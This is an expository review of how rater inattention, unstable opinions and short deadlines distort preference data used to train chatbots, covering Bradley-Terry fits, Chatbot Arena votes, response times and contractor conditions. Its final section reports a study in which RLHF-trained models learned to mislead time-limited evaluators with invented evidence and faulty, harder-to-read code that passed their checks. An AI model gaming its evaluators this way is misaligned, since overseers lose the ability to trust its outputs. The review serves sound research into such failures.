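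A developer could get that knowledge from experts who thoroughly correct a small random sample of drafts. If users turned out to fix only one false claim in twenty, the developer could count each fix twenty times when training on the size of edits. In the example above, that would raise the average amount of editing per false claim from a quarter of a word to five words. This wouldn't help with flaws that users never fix, because there would be no edits to count.

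## Comparisons made by raters with limited attention

Raters who compare two answers don't have to type corrections, but they still have to notice the difference that matters, and some differences are much harder to notice than others. Xing models what a reward model learns from comparisons when raters are more likely to notice some differences than others.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

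In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 are

default + β × (true value of answer 1 − true value of answer 2)

The true value of an answer is the value a rater would give it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is 1/κ in the formula for rational inattention, and it is zero when the choice doesn't depend on true values. The default covers anything else that affects the choice, such as an answer's position or format.

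Xing gives an exact derivation of this formula only under narrow conditions and otherwise treats it as a simplified description. The multiplier also combines effort and skill, so a low value may mean that raters hurried or lacked the knowledge to judge.

Suppose two chatbot answers about a child's fever differ slightly in clarity. Their true values are 0.1 apart, and raters see this difference well (β = 1). Another two answers are 2 apart because one recommends a dangerous dose, but few raters know the right dose, so β is 0.05. With no default, the log odds of choosing the better answer are β times the gap in value. This is 0.1 for both pairs, so raters choose the better answer 52.5 percent of the time. Xing describes the fever comparison as hard because the answers are close in value, and the dose comparison as hard because the difference is hidden from raters. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't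 include β, so it estimates a gap of 0.1 for both pairs. A chatbot trained on these estimates would treat the dangerous dose as no worse than the slight lack of clarity.

### When one score per answer can fit the votes

If A's Bradley-Terry score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's, then A's must be 3 higher than C's, so the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A sum to zero. Xing turns this into an exact test called the cycle condition. Some set of scores reproduces the observed log odds if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every such loop.

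Comparisons made with equal attention to every pair pass the test. For example, if β is 0.5 for every pair and there are no defaults, all the log odds are half the true gaps and still sum to zero. The reward model learns the right order, with every gap halved. A developer can offset the halving by weakening the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original version.

Votes cast with unequal attention usually fail the test, because the gaps around a loop shrink by different amounts and no longer cancel. But votes that pass can still mislead. If raters favour bulleted answers by the same amount in every comparison, the log odds still sum to zero, and the reward model can learn to add that amount to the score of every bulleted answer.

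### Three answers in the wrong order

Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the votes pass this test. Xing uses three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0, to show what can go wrong. Suppose A is correct but dense, B is readable and mostly right, and C is readable and wrong. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but they take in little of A, so both comparisons involving A have low multipliers.

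The log odds in favour of the better answer are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C, where ε is a small positive number. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Raters choosing the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
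| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

From A to B to C and back to A, the log odds sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Since this isn't zero, no scores can fit all three comparisons. When the log odds are small, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a projection: it finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the observed log odds, measured by squared error. With equal numbers of each comparison, C's score set to 0, and x and y standing for the scores of A and B, the fit minimises

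(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

At the minimum, 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so the fitted scores for A, B and C are x = 8ε/3, y = 10ε/3 and 0.

B therefore ends up above A, although A is better and the majority was right in every comparison. To remove the surplus of 5ε around the loop, the fit shifts each of the three gaps by 5ε/3, which is more than A's lead of ε over B. B ends up ahead because it beat C by a wider margin than A did. The reversal also occurs when the log odds aren't tiny. Xing found the same order at ε = 0.4, where 60 percent of raters prefer A to each of the others and 88 percent prefer B to C.

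The fitted order also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the data contained more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the projection would put A first, and the chatbot would learn a different order from the same raters and answers.

### What more labels can settle

More labels in the same proportions would only bring the scores closer to 8ε/3 and 10ε/3. A developer could recover the right order by following the majority in each pair, but that works only because the example has no defaults.

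Votes on a pair determine only one number, the log odds, but the model has three unknowns: the default, the multiplier and the true gap. The percentages in the table fit true values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with the multipliers shown. They fit equally well if the ranking is reversed, with true values of 0, 1 and 2. In that case the multiplier β could be 0.1 for every pair, with defaults of 0.2 towards A over B, 0.3 towards A over C, and 0.6 towards B over C. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes could not decide between them. A larger reward model or a statistical prior might favour one, but only because of its assumptions.

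Xing proves that, in general, any true values are compatible with any votes, given suitable defaults. If the defaults are known to be zero and β is positive, then with enough votes we can tell which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Showing each pair in both orders can cancel out a preference for the left-hand answer, but not a preference for the longer answer, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths.

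Low attention is expensive even when there are no defaults and the developer knows the multiplier. To find out which of two answers is better, with a chance of error of at most α, the developer needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β² × gap²)

labels. Halving β therefore quadruples this minimum. For a true gap of 1 and a 5 percent chance of error, it is 324 labels at β = 0.1 and 1,296 at β = 0.05. A simple majority vote would need more, about 1,080 and 4,330.

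Xing proves a related limit for developers who choose each comparison based on earlier votes. These developers may look for pairs that split raters evenly, because under the Bradley-Terry model votes on such pairs give the most information about the gap. But when raters have limited attention, an even split can also mean that the votes contain no information. If β is zero and there is no default, raters pick either response with equal probability.

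Paying for more careful comparisons can therefore be worthwhile even if it means collecting far fewer. Suppose that raters who spend five minutes on a pair have a β of 1, while those who spend 15 seconds have a β of 0.1. The slow raters produce a twentieth as many labels in the same time, but if the true gap between the two answers is 1, each of their labels carries about 90 times as much information about which answer is better.

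### Signs of unequal attention in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt and read answers from two unnamed AI models. They can vote for one of the answers, call a tie or say that both are bad. The site's leaderboard ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes.

Xing tested the cycle condition on Arena votes. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes reduced the data from 57,477 votes to 15,001, covering 74 pairs. The cyclic share, meaning the part of the variation in log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2 percent. Because chance alone produces some cycles, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which Bradley-Terry scores were exactly right. The cyclic share in these simulations averaged 2.5 percent, and few reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008).

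The result depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, p rose to 0.06, and when the data also included rarely compared pairs, the excess was no longer significant. The misfit is small in any case. The best scores lose about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and probably more than half of that is noise.

Attentive raters can also produce cycles if they want different things. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses such cycles. Arena votes come from many people and cover many kinds of prompt, and Xing acknowledges that this mix could explain the excess without any difference in attention.

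A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), complicates the attention explanation. It used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether votes between related models follow the Bradley-Terry scores. The log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation of models, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, visitors preferred the larger of two Llama 3 models in 64.7 percent of decisive votes, whereas their results against other opponents implied 60.3 percent. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

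Bakshi and colleagues note that limited attention should have the opposite effect, making votes less decisive when pairs are hard to tell apart. Some undecided visitors may have called a tie and so dropped out of the count. Visitors did call ties more often between versions of one model (44 percent) than between unrelated models (35 percent). But when the researchers included ties in their analysis, the factors remained above 1, at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13.

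Similar wording predicted more decisive votes. A defender of the attention model could reply that the few differences between similarly worded answers stand out and take less effort to find, so near-copies have a high multiplier. But if the model can explain both more and less decisive votes after the fact, neither result is strong evidence for it.

A correction with four to six extra parameters predicted new votes better, mostly because it handled ties better, but it barely changed the order of the models on the leaderboard. Xing's reversal therefore shows only what can happen. Finding a real reversal would require knowing the models' true values, which can't be worked out from the votes.

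Ordinary training data may make the problem even harder to spot. On Chatbot Arena, each model is compared with many others, which creates loops of comparisons to check. If a developer collects only two answers to each prompt, there are no loops within a prompt, and some pair of scores will always fit the votes exactly.

### Careless votes and fragile rankings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena get nothing extra for voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how the leaderboard would change if some visitors voted at random. They treated about 55,000 real votes as correct, replaced a share of them with random ones, and tracked the rankings of three models. With 10 percent random votes, two of the three models moved five places.

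Careless voting is probably less harmful than this result suggests. Random votes spread evenly over all pairs are close to the harmless case of equal attention, so on average they should shrink the gaps between models without reordering them much. One of the models fell two places with 5 percent random votes and rose five with 10 percent, which looks like chance. All three models together appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the votes, so their scores were already uncertain. Carelessness that depends on the answers would be more worrying. For instance, if visitors skim long answers, the multiplier will be lower for models that write at length, and extra votes will not correct the error.

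Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless, and disagreement between voters is poor evidence of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to rate essay-like answers on aspects such as reasoning and organisation, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement never rose above 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who discarded votes that disagreed with the majority would therefore lose careful judgments along with careless ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since overall rankings tend to agree more than single votes.

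Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the most influential votes among the same 57,477 that Xing used. Removing two votes changed which model ranked first, and removing three changed the top five. In both of the votes that decided first place, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower.

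These are the worst possible removals, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result mainly shows that the leading scores were close, not that the voters were careless. The same method changed the top team in a set of 109,892 professional basketball games by removing 17, and those results didn't depend on any rater's attention. The top model was much harder to change in a set of 3,355 expert votes on 80 carefully designed questions, where it took 92 removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain this. But that set covered only six models, so the leader may also have had a wider margin.

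*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that average attention on the site did not decline over time. The study followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. If voters had become less attentive, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have drifted towards half, but it showed no trend during the first seven and a half months of 2024. Attention could still have differed from one pair to another throughout.

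### What response times add

Votes alone can't distinguish a small gap from low attention, so developers could also record how raters reach their decisions. Xing tested this idea on data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gaps and could estimate each person's multiplier directly. The multipliers varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70.

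A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Choices carried so little information about size largely because, by design, either bar was equally likely to be the closer one at every size of difference. Many choices on the same pair would show how lopsided the votes were, but that would still give only the multiplier times the difference.

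People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the effect of one step in the true gap. This resembles a default, though people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model to explain why timing helps. The model assumes that noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other, and that cautious people have higher thresholds. The log odds of a choice depend only on the threshold multiplied by the gap in value between the options. A person with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.1 therefore chooses the better option 55 percent of the time, and so does a person with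 a threshold of 0.1 and a gap of 1. But the model predicts that the first person, who is more cautious, will take 100 times as long on average.

Echenique and colleagues prove that a developer with both choices and response times can recover the average preference of a group of anonymous raters, even if each rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that all the raters have the same threshold, which is doubtful if some are more careful than others or get tired. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times to overcome a limit of choices alone, and it too gives everyone the same threshold.

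Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. The method scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the average preference, while a method that used only the choices already scored about 0.994.

Comparing response times across raters is risky because some people are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as one rater's choices, and treats the faster choices as stronger preferences. On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83 percent of the data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports gains on image comparisons. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models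 do not yet include response times, although these take almost no effort to record.

Response times can help identify people who rush, but they can't reveal a difference that the rater has no way of seeing. In the experiment with tilted bars, larger differences were also easier to see, so response times naturally tracked them. A layperson comparing a right dose with a wrong one might hesitate as long as they would over two equally good answers, or might choose at once because nothing looks wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer within three seconds would even appear to have a strong preference.

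### Whether a better model of the rater is enough

If unequal attention distorts the Bradley-Terry model's estimates, an obvious remedy is to add the multiplier to the model and estimate it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists earlier methods that let such a parameter vary with the type of feedback, the rater's expertise or the individual rater. Xing's proof that votes can't separate the unknowns does not rule out these methods, because it applies when every pair can have its own multiplier and default. A model with fewer free parameters can learn more from the same votes, provided its restrictions are true.

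Suppose there are no defaults and each rater has one multiplier for all pairs. If two raters judge the same pairs many times, and one rater's log odds are always twice the other's, the model can estimate that the first rater is twice as attentive and give that rater's votes more weight. This method handles careless raters quite well.

Estimating each rater's attentiveness does not help with the dangerous dose. Suppose the two raters have multipliers of 1 and 0.5 for visible differences, so a visible gap of 2 gives log odds of 2 and 1. If both raters are 20 times worse at detecting a wrong dose, the same gap gives log odds of 0.1 and 0.05. The ratio between the raters hasn't changed, so the model correctly estimates that one is twice as attentive as the other, but it wrongly estimates the gap as only 0.1.

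If one rater is a pharmacist, the ratio will change on questions about doses, and the model will fit badly. The poor fit is a useful warning, but unless the developer knows which rater is the pharmacist, they can't tell from the votes whether that rater saw something the other missed or just has an unusual preference.

Bakshi and colleagues show how to test a richer model fairly. They tied the multipliers to facts fixed before they looked at the votes, such as whether two models came from the same company, rather than giving every pair its own multiplier. This left only a few extra numbers to estimate, and the votes could have proved the idea wrong. A developer could do the same with answer length or the prompt's technical difficulty. But length could affect both how well raters read an answer and how good the answer is, and votes alone may not separate the two.

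Adding detail to the reward model, rather than to the model of the rater, can make preference cycles more visible. A crude reward model may treat different answers as the same, which averages out contradictory votes about them. A finer one distinguishes the answers and has to fit the contradictory votes with one score per answer. Dong and colleagues found this trade-off in preferences about jokes and sushi and in synthetic data. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

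A different kind of label can help with some of these problems. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), rankings of three or more answers can reveal which groups of raters want different things, which pairwise choices cannot do. But ranking three long answers takes more reading than comparing two, so raters may give each answer less attention.

The experimenters who used tilted bars knew the true gaps, which most developers don't. A developer could imitate them by planting dangerous doses in otherwise good answers and giving each error an agreed value, say 2. If raters then prefer the answer without the error only 55 percent of the time, the log odds are 0.2, and with no default the multiplier is 0.1. The developer could then read a 55 percent vote on similar questions as a possible gap of 2 rather than 0.2. The correction would still be too small if the chatbot's own errors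 were harder to spot than the planted ones.

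## Ratings that change when the same question is asked again

In Xing's model, each answer has a true value to the rater, which more attention would reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used to train AI systems reflect no such value. Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. He took this to mean that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

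### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and propose consistency tests to tell them apart. One category, the non-attitude, carries no information about what the person values. A developer can detect a non-attitude by repeating the question later, because someone without an opinion has no reason to give a similar answer the second time.

A constructed preference is an opinion that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Researchers can test for one by rewording the question without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer changes. In a well-known example, people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference still provides some information, because it reflects things the person cares about, but it may change with the wording.

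A measurement artifact comes from the rating task, for instance when a rater misunderstands the scale or habitually picks the left-hand answer. Swapping the order of the answers reveals the left-hand habit. A genuine preference should stay the same under such changes and be consistent with the person's ratings of other items that raise the same issue.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a preference is genuine. A rater who leaves every slider in the middle is consistent, and so is one who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect the second problem.

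### What the repeated ratings show

The ratings come from two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

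Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted the pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The scores differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36 percent).

Both counts include differences that a careful rater might well show. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and the 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful in four of those pairs, and in 106 of the 240 cases people had rated that prompt higher, as expected. The three pairs meant to be equivalent give a cleaner measure, with the two ratings differing by more than 15 points in 29 percent of observations and by more than 30 in 17 percent.

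The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of almost 44,000 pairs. Many of these are probably different replies to the same prompt, because participants saw up to four models' replies to their opening prompt. A rater can prefer one of those replies to another without contradicting themselves.

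When the prompt, reply and model all had to match, 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings remained in PRISM, with scores 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

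The analysis includes these 44 pairs because their scores differed. It leaves out identical exchanges that people rated the same both times, so the 57 percent applies only to inconsistent ratings.

The categories also depend more on the researchers' reading of each exchange than on the scores. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that would explain it. They put all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, in that category, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges, but none of the other 18 cases. The paper's argument is mainly about contested values, but only four of the 44 cases involved them, and the researchers classed none of those four as a non-attitude.

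Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which people would rarely hit by hand on a slider without numbers. If the slider starts in the middle, participants may have left it there for some of these scores. After the opening turn, participants also rated two replies from the same model together, so some identical replies may have been on the screen at the same time.

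### Why the direction matters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. For each person, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. The half of the raters with higher ratios judged the prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Adding raters averages out errors only if the errors scatter evenly around the right value, so a safety filter trained on everyone's ratings could learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the consistent half.

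According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The simulation draws five raters at a time and labels a prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. But in the detailed results, 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent) flip when only the consistent half votes, and another 11 flip when only the inconsistent half votes. These add up to 28 flips, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine the two. The paper also states that filtering shifts the average rating by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would shift the average by about 6.6 points.

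Verdicts flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues aimed for 64 percent of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale. Their prompts also range from mild to severe within a theme, which makes the consistency ratio hard to interpret. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a 90 and every prompt about office work a 10. This rater looks perfectly consistent because the scores don't vary within each theme. Another rater scores the prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous. That rater's ratio is about 1, the same as for random answers, even though the scores track the danger closely. Some of the raters who look inconsistent may therefore have been the more discerning ones.

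Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model without the inconsistent raters, so the effect on a trained system is unknown. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, provides indirect evidence from reward models trained on comparisons with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10 percent at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong in a small model's training data and when 33 percent were wrong in a larger model's. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30 percent with the largest. This test probably exaggerates the damage from people with no opinion, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas such people would choose the other answer only about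 half the time.

### Low effort, no opinion, or an opinion built on the spot

In Xing's formula, a rater who makes little effort has an attention multiplier β near zero, and a rater with no opinion has a true gap of zero. Without a default, both kinds of rater split their votes almost evenly, so either may answer differently when asked again. When people form an opinion on the spot, the gap changes with whatever they are thinking about at the time.

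Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases sensibly, and because it varies with the wording and content of the question.

The attention checks rule out some of the inattention. Li and colleagues hid three prompts in the task that told people to give a rating within a stated range, and excluded the eight people out of 108 who failed any of them. If everyone was equally likely to lapse, that failure rate implies lapses on about 2.5 percent of prompts, or 5 percent of pairs. On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, about what such lapses would produce, but 24 percent did so on two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Complete lapses can't explain that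 difference. But the checks would catch only people who didn't read the prompt at all, and someone who skims can pass all three.

The link with wording and content is weaker evidence, because low effort would also produce it. In Krosnick's account of satisficing, people take more shortcuts on harder questions, and a person who skims will react to alarming words. Ratings of the two reactor prompts may also have depended on what people knew. The prompts' average ratings were 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. That person may have been firmly against sabotaging reactors but not recognised the second request as sabotage.

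An experiment could separate the three explanations by having people rate the same replies twice, a week apart, and making sure a random half of the raters read carefully. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow raters' reading and found that they tended to skip the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. It suggests asking comprehension questions about the later parts. The experiment could also change the emphasis of the question for some people, for example by mentioning beforehand that many users value a direct answer.

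| Explanation | Careful reading, same question | Careful reading, changed emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Ratings become stable | Ratings stay stable |
| No opinion | Ratings still vary at random | Ratings still vary at random |
| Opinion built on the spot | Ratings are fairly stable if the context is the same | Ratings move towards the emphasis |

The last two rows would be hard to tell apart in practice, because people without an opinion may also follow a hint. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A "no preference" button wouldn't solve this problem, since survey respondents also use such options to avoid thinking.

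### Other repeat tests

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

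People could have preferences and still give the same answer twice only 68 percent of the time. This would happen if they chose their favourite 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The Bradley-Terry model already allows for weak preferences like this, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can often learn from them. But the rate would also be 68 percent if people had a firm opinion on 36 percent of the pairs and answered at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because under both, 52 percent of the pairs would get three matching answers. Asking a fourth time would reveal only a slight difference, with four matching answers on 41 percent of the pairs under the first explanation and 44 percent under the second.

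Some ratings are much more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed people the same pairs of AI responses again after a delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. They were rating how similar the responses were, which they could check by rereading them, so the result may not extend to questions of taste or values.

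People can also change their ratings because they have learned something. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored some images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the changes to the rater getting better at noticing errors in how the images represented the community. If they are right, the older ratings are less reliable, and a consistency test would wrongly penalize the rater for improving. Data from one rater can't show how common this is.

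Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared AI responses and explained their choices. Four times each, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They let 91 percent of these swaps pass without objection, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. About 40 percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The lack of objections could mean that their preferences were weak, but people may also have trusted the page or not bothered to object.

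### When more effort helps

Suppose two replies differ by 2 in true value to a rater, and better working conditions raise β from 0.1 to 1. With no default, the rater's chance of choosing the better reply rises from 55 to 88 percent, and the chance of making the same choice twice rises from 50 to 79 percent. If the true gap is zero, both chances stay at 50 percent however high β goes. If a developer pays a rater to spend an extra five minutes on a greeting, the rater may still have no preference, and a conscientious rater might invent one to justify the time.

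Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving exchanges like greetings out of the preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. They suggest asking about each quality separately when raters form their opinions on the spot. A rater who wavers between calling a reply "balanced" and calling it "evasive" might give steady scores for fairness and for usefulness, though the developer would still have to decide how much each score should count.

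They also recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. To measure each person's consistency, they recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals with much confidence. If a rater gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeated comparisons, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be about 50 to 90 percent. Pooling the repeats across raters would show much more reliably which kinds of question get unstable answers.

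## Raters who have only minutes to check an answer

A rater may have a firm opinion and the knowledge to judge an answer, but too little time to use either. Contractors who rated answers for Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, complained of this in 2023. Their deadlines could be as short as three minutes per answer, according to documents that Bloomberg saw (Alba, 2023, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*). The answers covered subjects such as drug doses and state laws, in which the raters had no specific expertise. *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, Search Engine Land's summary of an Insider report, gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes for Google's raters. By comparison, annotators in the study of marked passages took seven minutes on average to compare two long answers to a hard query.

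Google's guidelines asked raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require them to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. One sample answer got the release year of a Michael Jackson film wrong by five years, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. That seems reasonable for a film, but another example in the instructions concerned the right dose of a blood pressure drug, where a mistake could be more serious.

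Google told Bloomberg that it tests its products rigorously and has other ways of improving accuracy. It suggested that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and said ratings do not directly affect its models' output. It also disputed the workers' claim that software flagged them for exceeding time targets, and said its suppliers, who employ the workers, decide their hours and tasks. Ratings could still affect output indirectly, for instance if they help Google choose between two versions of a model.

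Raters were still describing tight limits in 2025. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July of that year for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of the 69 percent who had target times, more than half said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. A rater at another firm said a ten-minute video review earned only five minutes' pay. These two accounts come from individual workers, and the survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) reported on an organising campaign at one of Google's contractors, and Google again replied that the employer was responsible for working conditions.

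More than 60 percent of the workers with target times said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because there wasn't enough time. This may keep some careless ratings out of the data, but it could also bias the ratings that remain. Raters who realise that a dose needs checking, for example, may be more likely to skip the task than raters who don't. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters without the necessary expertise to pass specialised answers to someone else, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

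### An experiment with three- and ten-minute limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' work on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every one of its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

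For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they first studied how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people).

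The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read in full. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

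| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward, the readers did worse than chance. Their wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points while approval rose by only 6, so unless the model became less accurate, the readers must also have rejected more of its correct answers. For programs, the two figures rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that nearly all the additional mistakes came from students approving faulty programs.

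The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. The readers still used the full three minutes. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but faulty programs now often passed all of them. The programs had also become harder to read. In the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and readers found the invented evidence in them more convincing.

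Raters could also approve a larger share of wrong answers just because training had removed the obvious mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers have obvious faults and another 20 percent have hidden ones, and raters catch 90 percent of the obvious faults but only 10 percent of the hidden ones. They then approve half of the wrong answers. If training reduces the obvious faults to 2 percent without changing the hidden ones, the model is better, but raters approve 83 percent of its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating the share only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, the wrong answers themselves had become harder to reject.

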